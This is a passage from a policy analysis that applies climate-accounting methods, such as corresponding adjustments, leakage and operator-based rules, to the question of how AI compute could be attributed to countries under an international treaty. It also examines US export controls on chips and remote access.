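### Airlines, companies and buyers without a target

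When an airline buys an emission cut to meet its obligations under CORSIA, no country subtracts it from its emissions. The guidance covers such purchases under "other international mitigation purposes", and the selling country still has to add the tons back.

The totals still add up because international flights are outside national inventories. Suppose A sells its 10 million tons of cuts to airlines whose flights emit 10 million tons. A's figure rises to 110 million tons and B's stays at 80 million. The sum, 190 million tons, equals the two countries' 180 million plus the flights' 10 million. The airlines' offsetting records replace the second national entry, so someone has to make sure no airline uses the same cut twice.

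For these uses, the seller can choose whether the first transfer takes place when it authorizes the cut, when a registry issues the credit or when the airline uses it. If the seller chooses the last option and the airline keeps the credit for several years, the adjustment could come after the seller has closed its accounts for the target period. In Baku, countries added deadlines for using credits, which should make this less likely.

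A country without a climate target can't take part in Article 6 trades, but a company can buy cuts to support its own climate claims. If the seller's government authorizes this use, it makes the same adjustment as for an airline. Otherwise, the cut still counts toward the seller's national target, which the company has helped to meet.

Under another part of Article 6, the UN runs a crediting mechanism that issues both kinds of credits. According to a second Baku draft (UNFCCC, 2024), a government can authorize a credit after it has been issued, but only within a set time and before anyone has transferred it. The government must then make the adjustment.

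### When a seller withdraws its authorization

A government might regret a sale if it is about to miss its own target. Suppose A withdraws its authorization after B has paid for and used the 10 million tons. If A removes its adjustment but B keeps its own, their combined figure falls back to 170 million tons. If B has to remove its adjustment too, the accounts balance, but B has paid for a cut it can't use.

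Before the Baku summit, *COP29 briefing and recommendations on Article 6* (2024), by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, called for a ban on changing an authorization once a buyer had received or used the cuts. Countries chose a more flexible rule, under which an authorization has to explain when changes can occur and, according to Carbon Market Institute's *Article 6.2 Factsheet* (2024), how the process will avoid double counting.

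That lets governments set their own terms, which the registries must then apply. According to comments published by UNFCCC, a draft procedure for the UN mechanism's registry gave no guidance for sellers whose terms allow changes after the first transfer. A buyer would therefore be wise to negotiate compensation in advance.

### What corresponding adjustments need

Corresponding adjustments work only under certain conditions, which would also apply to similar entries for rented chips:

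- Both countries keep inventories. Without one, a country has no reliable figure to adjust.
- Both have limits in the same unit. If the seller has no limit, adding tons back costs it nothing. If the units differ, the result depends on the conversion.
- Someone compares the two accounts. If A adds 8 million tons for a sale and B subtracts 10 million, 2 million tons disappear from the total, and neither account shows the error on its own.

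The UN secretariat makes this comparison and can notify the countries of a mismatch. The expert reviewers can recommend a correction, but only the countries can change their entries. Countries can also mark information as confidential, which keeps it off the UN's public platform and makes it harder for outsiders to find errors.

Carbon Market Watch wanted persistent inconsistencies to go to the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement. After the Baku summit, critics quoted in Scoop's *COP29* complained that countries still faced no deadline for correcting problems and no clear penalties. These critics may be underestimating the buyer's influence, since a buyer that loses its cut because of a bad entry has a strong reason to complain. But when a mismatch lets both countries report lower emissions, neither has much reason to point it out.

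### Article 6 in practice by late 2026

Governments are signing deals to trade emission cuts, though the known volumes are small compared with national emissions. In June 2026, India and Japan adopted rules for their joint crediting program (Odisha Diary, *India and Japan Adopt Rules of Implementation for Joint Crediting Mechanism*, 2026). In November, Norway signed an agreement to buy 8.8 million tons of cuts from Morocco (Enerdata, *Norway plans to purchase 8.8 MtCO₂ of emission reductions from Morocco*, 2026). Britain emitted about that much in nine days in 2024. On December 2, the project developer South Pole announced three agreements involving Switzerland, Malawi and Nepal (Sustainability Online, *South Pole announces three Article 6 carbon market agreements*, 2026).

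After agreeing to sell cuts, the seller still has to make them and have them verified before it can transfer any tons, and some projects will probably deliver less than planned. Some trades had already taken place by the Baku summit, and the critics quoted in Scoop said investigations had found problems with early ones.

The reporting system is also incomplete. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the 2026 climate summit, counted 140 first reports under the Paris Agreement's transparency rules and 112 completed expert reviews by mid-November. These reviews cover countries' general climate reports, so they don't show how many Article 6 sales had matching entries. The next reports are due on December 31, 2026. The decisive reports for targets that end in 2030 will probably not arrive until 2032, because a report due at the end of 2030 can't include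 that whole year's emissions.

Recent summits have barely changed the method. The 2025 summit in Brazil produced more technical guidance on initial reports and reviews, according to Morgan Lewis' *COP30* (2025). The 2026 summit in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main political agreement, which at least 32 countries rejected, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

Countries adopted several separate decisions in Antalya, including one on Article 6, according to *COP31 After the Breakdown* (2026), a post on the blog Erkan's Field Diary. They also agreed to give the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries cope with climate change, new income from carbon markets, according to Sustainability Online's *Adaptation Fund announces new sources of finance from carbon markets* (2026). Neither report mentions a change to corresponding adjustments.

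Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that under a separate agenda item, countries couldn't agree on guidance about the features of national targets and postponed the subject to their next session. This failure may matter more for the method, because such guidance could encourage countries to set targets in the same unit and for the same years, which would make many of the special rules for adjustments unnecessary.

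## How would the same data center count under each rule?

Most of the rules for assigning emissions to countries have a counterpart for AI compute. To compare these counterparts, suppose a company from state O owns and runs a data center in state H with 100,000 chips. It uses 70,000 of them for a chatbot, with half the users in H and half in state U. A firm from state R rents the other 30,000 to train a new model. A factory in state T made all the chips.

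| Rule | Carbon counterpart | H | O | R | U | T | No country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Territorial accounting | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Owner or operator | Nationality of the carrier | 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renter | Consumption-based accounting | 0 | 70,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End user | Where passengers come from | 35,000 | 0 | 0 | 35,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Chip maker | Extraction-based accounting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
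| Equal split between host and renter | Shared responsibility | 50,000 | 35,000 | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the renter rule, a chip counts against the country of whoever directs the computation, so O still counts the 70,000 chips that its company uses itself. This rule only loosely matches consumption-based accounting, which would trace the chatbot's compute to the people who use it in H and U. However, input-output tables treat a firm's investments as final purchases, so if statisticians classed the new model as an investment, the 30,000 chips used to train it would count against R.

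The end-user rule assigns those 30,000 chips to no country because nobody uses a model that is still in training. Statisticians could wait and assign them to the model's later users, much as Torpman would spread the emissions from building a house over its residents. But countries would then learn their totals years late, and chips used to train a model the firm never released would never be counted.

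The chip-making rule is ambiguous because a chip can be designed in one country and made in another. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, but chips from Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. The rule could therefore attribute a data center's compute to Taiwan or the United States, depending on whether it counts the manufacturer or the designer as the chip's maker.

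Dror Poleg's published chart of training compute by country already divides a multinational model's compute equally among the countries involved, so that it counts only once. An equal split is easy to apply, but nothing about the model requires the shares to be equal.

### Every country can count zero

Each of the five countries in the example has no compute under at least one rule. If H counts by owner and the other four count by host, all five report zero, even though 100,000 chips are running. If each country instead picks the rule that gives it the most, they report a total of 365,000 chips.

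A government might want a high count at first. If the agreement set each country's ceiling as a percentage of its compute in a starting year, H would gain by claiming all 100,000 chips in that year and switching to the owner rule later. Denmark's adjustment for imported power had a similar effect. An agreement would therefore have to specify the counting rule for both the starting year and later years.

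### Where the chips are and who owns them

Customs records provide the best totals by host country so far. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. But these records miss some smuggled chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

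Cloud companies could provide better figures, but according to TIME, they treat the number of chips in each location as highly confidential. Researchers have therefore counted "cloud regions", clusters of connected data centers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes an Oxford study that found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries. The United States had 26 of these regions (20 percent) and China had 22 (17 percent).

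These shares are very different from 72 and 10 percent. One reason is that the study covers only public cloud companies. Another is that it counts a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with 100,000. OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, which uses the same kind of count, acknowledges that this method shows which types of chip are available in a place but not how many.

Ownership is easier to trace because chip makers and their customers disclose many large sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent, less than any one of the top American companies.

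A national count requires the owner's nationality but not its name. Besides the 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to a company, another 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese buyers, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The owner's nationality is therefore known for about 83 percent of the 20.2 million chips.

However, these figures depend on what "owning" means. Epoch AI informally assigns chips to the technology company behind them, even when outside investors own part of the data center through a joint venture. If O's company moved its chips into a joint venture and investors from another country bought 80 percent of it, a rule based on strict legal ownership would assign 80,000 chips to the investors' country, even though O's company still decided how to use them.

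### The 775 data center projects

The operator may be a better choice than the legal owner, because it runs the chips day to day. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied how often foreign companies operate data centers. They searched public sources on 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 existing or planned data center projects in 123 of them. The projects total $360 billion of investment, which the study uses as a stand-in for compute.

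| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | About 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operate fewer than one in five projects, but their projects are much larger than average and account for three-quarters of the investment where the operator is known. Many governments have paid for local data centers to gain more control over their own computing, but Richardson and colleagues conclude that a local data center doesn't guarantee that control if a foreign company runs it.

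The study has several weaknesses as a measure of AI compute. Its data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include projects that companies may never build, and it assumes that a dollar buys the same compute everywhere. Information on projects in China is scarce. Richardson and colleagues also count a company as an operator if it runs the data center or provides cloud services there, though these can be different companies.

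Still, the study gives a rough idea of how much compute could go uncounted. If 72 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, they operate about 13 percent of the world total abroad. That 13 percent would go uncounted if the US government counted only compute located in the United States and the host countries counted only compute operated by their own companies.

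### Who uses the chips

Compute totals by host country are a poor guide to who uses the compute because, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out, many large systems are available remotely. Ownership is also a poor guide. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million.

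The estimates are less precise than the ownership data. Google doesn't publish how it divides its large stock of chips between its AI lab (Google DeepMind), its other products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

It can also be unclear who the user is. Microsoft rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them out to its own customers. It also sells access to OpenAI's models on its cloud. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* discusses whether a lab's total should include only the compute it directly procures and controls. A treaty with a renter rule would have to specify this too.

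For OpenAI and Anthropic, the choice between the owner rule and the renter rule makes little difference to national totals, because they rent mainly from other American companies. It matters much more for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the compute available to Chinese companies from four sources:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 |
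| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 |

An owner count based on official sales would include only the first two, or about 1.4 million. A complete host count would add the smuggled chips and reach 1.8 million. A renter count would also add the chips abroad and reach 2.8 million. China's share of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents would be 7 percent under the owner count, 9 percent under the host count and 14 percent under the renter count.

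The last two rows of the table are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's range for remote access is 0.6 to 1.8 million, and none of the four large American cloud companies would say how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. But a separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese AI models need, also came to about 2.8 million.

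One of the largest sources of remote compute is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving China's ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. If Oracle owns the chips and ByteDance rents them, they could count against Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership or China by rental. In a negotiation, the United States would have good reason to want the renter rule for this cluster, and China just as much reason to oppose it.

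### Who can stop a computation?

The UN secretariat's first question about bunker fuels was whether a country could control the emissions it would have to count. For compute, suppose the firm from R starts a training run that a treaty prohibits. The five countries have very different powers:

- H can send inspectors to the data center and cut off its power.
- O can order its company to end the rental.
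- R can prosecute the firm.
- U can block the chatbot, but that wouldn't affect the training run.
- T can refuse to sell more chips, but it can't recall the ones in H.

The host has the most direct power. Vili Lehdonvirta, who took part in the Oxford study, told TIME that a country with AI infrastructure on its territory can enforce compliance. The host can shut chips down, but finding out what they are doing is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to identify a chip's activity from outside signs such as power use. H might need the operator's help to tell a prohibited training run from a busy chatbot.

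The owner's country can ask for that help wherever its company operates. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law recognizes a country's jurisdiction over its citizens and companies abroad, as well as over activity on its territory. Governments already use this power to obtain data. According to Tech Policy Press, a US law compels American cloud companies to disclose data they control, wherever they store it, and a Chinese law requires Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work abroad.

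Several countries can therefore claim authority over the same chips. Richardson and colleagues caution that a legal claim doesn't guarantee control, which also depends on the company's cooperation and the government's power to enforce its orders. If H and O gave conflicting orders, the company would be in much the same position as the airlines that faced conflicting EU and Chinese laws in 2012.

The host, owner and renter rules all assign compute to a country that can do something about it. The end-user rule does this poorly, and the chip-making rule does it only for future chips, not existing ones.

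### What each rule would miss

Like the options for bunker fuels, each of the compute rules has gaps in its coverage and ways around it:

| Rule | Compute it could miss | A way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Smuggled or hidden chips | Put the chips in a country without a cap |
| Owner | Chips with unknown owners | Sell the chips to a foreign company and lease them back |
| Renter | Idle chips | Rent through a company in another country |
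| End user | Training and research | Disguise where users are |
| Chip maker | Chips made before the agreement | Make chips in a country without a cap |

An owner rule could also unintentionally give the same result as a host rule. If O's company holds the chips through an established subsidiary in H, H would count them under the residence principle. To avoid this, the rule would have to trace ownership to the parent company, as Richardson and colleagues did by using the location of headquarters. Companies can move their headquarters too, but that is harder than reflagging a ship.

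Epoch AI reports that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and the rest to serving users. The end-user rule would leave the research and training half unassigned, including the training runs that most proposed agreements are meant to limit.

The renter rule needs a record of use over time, whereas the host and owner rules can also work with a single count of chips. Suppose the firm from R rents its 30,000 chips for 90 days and finishes in March. If inspectors count chips on December 31, R's total is zero, although its firm used about 65 million chip-hours that year.

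The chip-making rule covers new chips best, because even smuggled chips are made in a factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory couldn't produce frontier AI chips today, since such factories are too large and complex to hide. They expect secret production to become easier if dangerous AI systems need less compute, because simpler chips would then be enough.

### Which rule is fair?

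Under the host rule, H counts 100,000 chips even though only 35,000 of them serve its residents. Counting bunker fuel where ships buy it would have had a similar effect on the Netherlands. H gets the benefits that the OECD attributes to having data centers nearby, including jobs, investment and faster AI services, but the profits go to O and R gets a new model.

Countries without data centers benefit most from the host rule, because their residents can use AI from abroad while the country's own total stays at zero. In the Oxford data, Brazil is the only South American country with public cloud AI chips, and South Africa is the only African one. The end-user rule would attribute more compute to countries without data centers. That seems fairer if the purpose is to charge people for the AI they use, but less fair if the purpose is to hold developers responsible for dangerous training.

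The owner rule would place most of the burden on the United States. This fits the argument that those who control and profit from an activity should be responsible for it, but American negotiators would be unlikely to welcome the rule. It would also do little to limit most countries that host AI chips, because in the Oxford data only the United States, China and a few European countries have data centers run by their own companies. The study covers nine large cloud companies, so it may miss smaller local ones.

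Attributing compute to the country where the chips were made would give the most lopsided result. Taiwan would be assigned nearly all of the world's AI compute, including compute from chips that Americans designed, bought and used. Taiwan also can't easily join a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest a workaround based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but accepts international inspections under a separate arrangement.

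Negotiators could correct an unfair count by adjusting the ceilings. For example, they could raise H's ceiling by 65,000 chips because it hosts that many for people and firms abroad. But if those customers left, H would keep the higher ceiling and could use the extra allowance for its own chips.

### What the proposed agreements count

Of the eight main proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, none sets national ceilings, but seven include a registry of chip locations. Only two would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

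The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues uses more than one rule, but mainly follows the host rule for existing chips. H would have 120 days to register its large groups of chips and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The entries would include the chips' location, type, number, serial numbers and connections to each other. They wouldn't have to include the owner or renter, and the chips could stay in private hands.

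The draft would require each country to stop prohibited training runs by "any entity within its jurisdiction". If the chips are H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed, the firm from R would reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 hours. H has jurisdiction over the data center, O over the company that operates it, and R over the firm that rents the chips, so all three could have a duty to stop the run. This overlap does little harm in a ban on individual runs.

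The same wording could lead to double counting in the register. The draft requires each country to register chips within its jurisdiction but doesn't define "jurisdiction". It refers elsewhere to "borders and jurisdictions", which suggests that jurisdiction can extend beyond a country's territory. H and O might then both register the same 100,000 chips. Inspectors could spot the duplicates from the serial numbers, but the draft has no rule for deciding which country should keep the chips on its register. It would need one if negotiators ever added national ceilings.

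The draft would also let its governing council, initially the United States and China, cap how many AI chips factories produce each year. Like the chip-making rule, this would regulate compute where chips are made. But the cap would apply to the whole world, so Taiwan wouldn't be held responsible for chips it makes for other countries.

The draft deals with renters mainly through monitoring. A firm from a country outside the agreement could still rent chips in a member country, where inspectors would check that it didn't use them for prohibited training. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a stricter option.

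Scher and Thiergart's earlier proposal comes closest to an account of chip-hours. Under their "compute accounting", a data center would record what its chips did, inspectors would check the records, and the data center would have to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for were too few for a prohibited run. In a 30-day month, the 100,000 chips in H provide 72 million chip-hours, while a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 700,000. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' time. If the records also named each customer, they would supply the data that a renter rule now lacks.

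## Which climate remedies would work for offshore and rented compute?

If only some countries capped their AI compute, the cap could push AI work into other countries, much as a carbon price can push steelmaking abroad. As with carbon, the leakage rate for compute is the increase that the cap causes in other countries, divided by the reduction in the capped countries. If the capped countries run 1 million fewer chips than they would have without the cap, and other countries run 600,000 more because of it, the rate is 60 percent.

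The leakage rate is less useful for a ban on large training runs. If a ban stops ten runs at home and one of them moves abroad, leakage is only 10 percent, but that run may be the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

### How compute could leak

Companies could build new data centers outside the cap. Data centers are probably easier to relocate than steel mills, because most of the money goes into chips and other equipment that cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries and found the United Arab Emirates and the United States the most attractive. A one-year delay would reduce the American site's value by about $540 million, or 5 percent, and the United States would fall to fifth place, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A cap that delayed permission by a year might therefore be enough to send projects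 abroad. These results are tentative, and building abroad would take time. Even in the Emirates, the fastest of the ten, it takes about 22 months to get from approval to the first running chips.

Renting is much quicker. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 are available to rent. Remote customers face limited allocations, slower connections and sometimes queues, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*, but a developer that can't train at home would probably accept that. Renting doesn't by itself add chips. If the developer rents 10,000 foreign chips that another customer had been using, compute outside the cap grows only when the provider buys more.

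Chips that members no longer buy could also go to other countries. Suppose chipmakers produce 10 million chips a year, and a cap lowers members' purchases from 8 million to 5 million. If chipmakers keep producing 10 million and cut prices until they all sell, other countries buy 5 million instead of 2 million, and the leakage rate is 100 percent. If production falls to 8.5 million, other countries buy 3.5 million and the leakage rate is 50 percent. The rate is zero only if production falls by the full 3 million. Members could also sell their used chips abroad, unless the agreement forbids it.

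This third channel resembles the effect of cheaper fuel on carbon leakage, and it could be the largest. Without a limit on chip production, a cap on purchases or use would do little to reduce the world total.

### What US export controls show

US export controls on AI chips are the closest real test, although they restrict who can get the chips and don't cap anyone's total. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China or with a parent company there, even if the buyer is in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

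BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company's data center in Malaysia needed licensed chips, but the same company could therefore rent identical chips from a Malaysian provider without a license.

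Chinese developers used this option. In July 2026 White House official Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of training its model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the controls. An August 2026 article in the Chinese magazine Caijing, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, explained that such rentals were mostly legal, unless the customer was under US sanctions, hid its identity behind a shell company or moved the chips to China. Data center professionals told the magazine that many Chinese companies now train their models abroad and run them at home.

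In November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A few days later, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described several companies trying to rent chips abroad before Washington tightened its rules. Developers might react the same way to an announced compute cap.

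These cases show that demand can move across borders, but they aren't enough to calculate a leakage rate. ChinaTalk's estimates of smuggled and rented chips add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These two routes made up for 37 percent of the lost purchases if the controls prevented Chinese companies from buying 4 million, and 74 percent if they prevented only 2 million. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and they would probably have rented some foreign chips anyway.

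The growth of data centers in Malaysia is hard to interpret for the same reason. Caijing cites Structure Research figures showing that contracted capacity in the state of Johor rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300. Chinese demand displaced by the controls surely explains some of that growth, but American cloud companies also expanded in the region.

### The new US rule on remote access

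The United States closed much of this gap on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before shipping advanced chips to any data center in the world that they know will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

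Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chips' combined speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That many chips, running at 40 percent of maximum speed, would take about 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A single data center could therefore stay below the US threshold and still complete a training run that the treaty would prohibit.

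A second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the shipper reports the transaction.

Congress has also been considering the Remote Access Security Act. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and that it would let the government apply export controls to remote access when the use of an item could pose a serious security risk. The bill was still going through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud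 services too narrowly.

The Senate sponsors had said BIS lacked authority to require a license for remote access, according to Senator McCormick's office (2025). The new rule partly avoids this problem by controlling shipments of chips instead of rental contracts. But for existing data centers, the stated threat is "future export restrictions", which wouldn't worry an operator that needs no more American chips. It is too early to know whether Chinese companies will rent less because of the rule.

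### Corresponding adjustments for chip-hours

An agreement could instead allow foreign rentals and adjust each country's account. The host would subtract the chip-hours that foreigners rent, and the renter's country would add them. These adjustments are the reverse of those for traded emission cuts under the Paris Agreement, because the renter is buying the use of something the cap limits.

Suppose host country H has 100,000 chips and renter country R has 20,000, all running year-round. A firm from R rents 30,000 of H's chips for 90 days, or about 65 million chip-hours.

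| Million chip-hours | Used on its territory | Adjustment | Figure compared with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| H (host) | 876 | −65 | 811 |
| R (renter) | 175 | +65 | 240 |
| Total | 1,051 | 0 | 1,051 |

The method breaks down if only one of the two belongs to the agreement:

| Members | H's entry | R's entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −65 | +65 | One country counts the rental |
| Only H | −65 | None | Nobody counts the rental |
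| Only R | None | +65 | R counts the rental, if it knows about it |

The first gap is easy to close by letting H subtract rented hours only after another member confirms that it will add them. Rentals to outsiders would then count against H's own allowance, so H would have a reason to limit them or charge more for them.

The second gap is harder to close because a provider outside the agreement has no duty to tell R who its customers are. R would have to get the information from its own firms. Tax authorities could help, since a company has to declare a large foreign cloud bill to deduct it from its profits. But R's government might not look very hard for bills that raise R's total.

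Adjustments also need national limits in chip-hours, which no proposed agreement contains, and a common conversion between chips. If H counts each hour on a newer chip as 2.5 H100-hours and R counts it as 2, renting out 10 million hours on that chip removes 25 million H100-hours from H's account and adds 20 million to R's. This remedy might work well among countries that already keep compatible accounts, but it would do little about leakage to countries that don't.

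### Conditions on chips and cloud services

Border rules can reach non-members because members can attach conditions to their exports. The United States already does this for some chip sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register limits shipments of a given product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen its remote users.

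Such conditions work only if buyers have no good alternative supplier, which is more realistic for AI chips than for steel. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. An agreement that included the countries in Nvidia's supply chain could therefore put conditions on most new chips, though it would have less influence over the millions already in use abroad.

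But too many conditions can alienate buyers. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined controls on the destination, volume and end users of advanced chips, according to Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Companies and allied governments protested, and four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repealed it.

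Members could also set conditions for imports of AI services, such as requiring a foreign company that wants to sell a chatbot in a member country to show how much compute it used and where it trained the model. This is similar to the EU's charge on imported steel, but the EU bases that charge on its carbon price. A compute cap has no such price unless members trade allowances, so it would be simpler to require the company to open all its data centers to inspectors.

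A condition of this kind would matter to companies that need customers in member countries, but it would not stop a military laboratory or a developer that sells only at home.

The reverse condition is easier to enforce. Members could refuse to rent their own chips to firms from countries outside the agreement, but only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare includes this policy.

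### A separate account for each cloud company

International aviation and shipping have rules that apply to operators instead of national totals. Cloud companies could have similar rules, with each company accounting for all its chips worldwide. Governments would enforce the rules but wouldn't have to agree on which country to attribute the chips to.

A regime that counts each company's compute worldwide could start with few companies, because five American ones own most of the world's AI compute. Moving chips from Texas to Malaysia would not change a company's total. Richardson and colleagues also see data center operators as a way to regulate chips that are already abroad, which ordinary export controls do poorly.

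The main loophole would be smaller providers. If the rules covered only the five giants, a developer could rent from another company, as Moonshot reportedly tried to do in Europe. The rules would have to cover every provider above a fairly low size threshold, including Chinese ones such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. Otherwise the large companies could complain that the rules drove customers to their competitors.

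The United States has already tried separate export rules for approved operators. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) made it quicker to export chips to approved data centers in certain countries. The current exemption for American companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil also gives easier access to chips in return for reporting. These arrangements regulate exports and don't limit a company's total compute, but they show that governments can treat operators differently from the countries they operate in.

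Aviation's reliance on offsets would be harder to copy. An airline can pay someone else to avoid a ton of CO2. A cloud company over its limit would have to pay another company to leave chips idle, and inspectors would have to verify that those chips would otherwise have been running. Capping each company's compute and letting companies trade allowances seems more practical.

### Using access to a market

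A large country could, on its own, require any company that wants its chips or customers to follow its rules worldwide. The EU did this when it charged airlines for emissions from entire flights, including the parts outside its airspace. The US rule on remote access similarly covers contracts between foreign companies, such as a Malaysian data center and a Chinese developer.

China reacted much as it had in 2012. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Neither statement included a specific measure.

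The United States has more leverage than the EU had, because Chinese developers can't easily replace Nvidia's chips. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the supply chain depends on critical minerals whose chokepoints lie outside the democratic world, and China could restrict exports of those it controls.

Host countries have their own reasons to object. In Malaysia, a local cloud company now faces a license requirement for advanced chips that an American competitor can avoid. The EU's charge failed even though it treated all airlines on a route equally. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion, so a host could come under pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

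Market access would therefore work best for enforcing rules that the main powers had already accepted. If the United States and China both belonged to an agreement, a data center in a third country would have few other places to buy chips or find large customers. If either used the method against the other, it would risk the kind of retaliation that made the EU retreat.

### Shuffling work between data centers

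Even if no chips move, a provider can change which of its data centers does what. This is the counterpart of resource shuffling in California's electricity market. Suppose a company has 50,000 chips in a member country and 50,000 outside the agreement. The agreement limits large-scale training but not chatbots, and the company swaps the two kinds of work:

| | Work in the member country | Work outside | Chips training, as counted | Chips actually training |
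|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Training | Chatbots | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| After | Chatbots | Training | 0 | 50,000 |

Users would hardly notice the swap, but it helps only if the rule treats some kinds of work or customers differently. If the rule caps all of a country's chip-hours, the member country's total would be the same before and after the swap.

The US rule does distinguish between customers, so providers could shuffle customers too. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 7,000 H100s at one data center, about nine times the threshold. The provider could instead put 700 at each of ten sites and stay below the threshold at every site. BIS anticipated this by adding up the compute of "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unit. To avoid being counted together, the ten sites would have to operate separately, which makes a single large training run much harder but doesn't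 prevent smaller ones.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, but it shows that a drop in the counted total might mean little. As in California, a regulator would struggle to tell whether a company had reorganized its network for commercial reasons or to lower its count.

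Counting a company's chips worldwide would prevent swaps between its own sites, though not between companies. Members could also presume that any site closed to inspectors does prohibited training, which would give the company a reason to open its foreign sites. The presumption would have to carry a real penalty, such as losing access to new chips.

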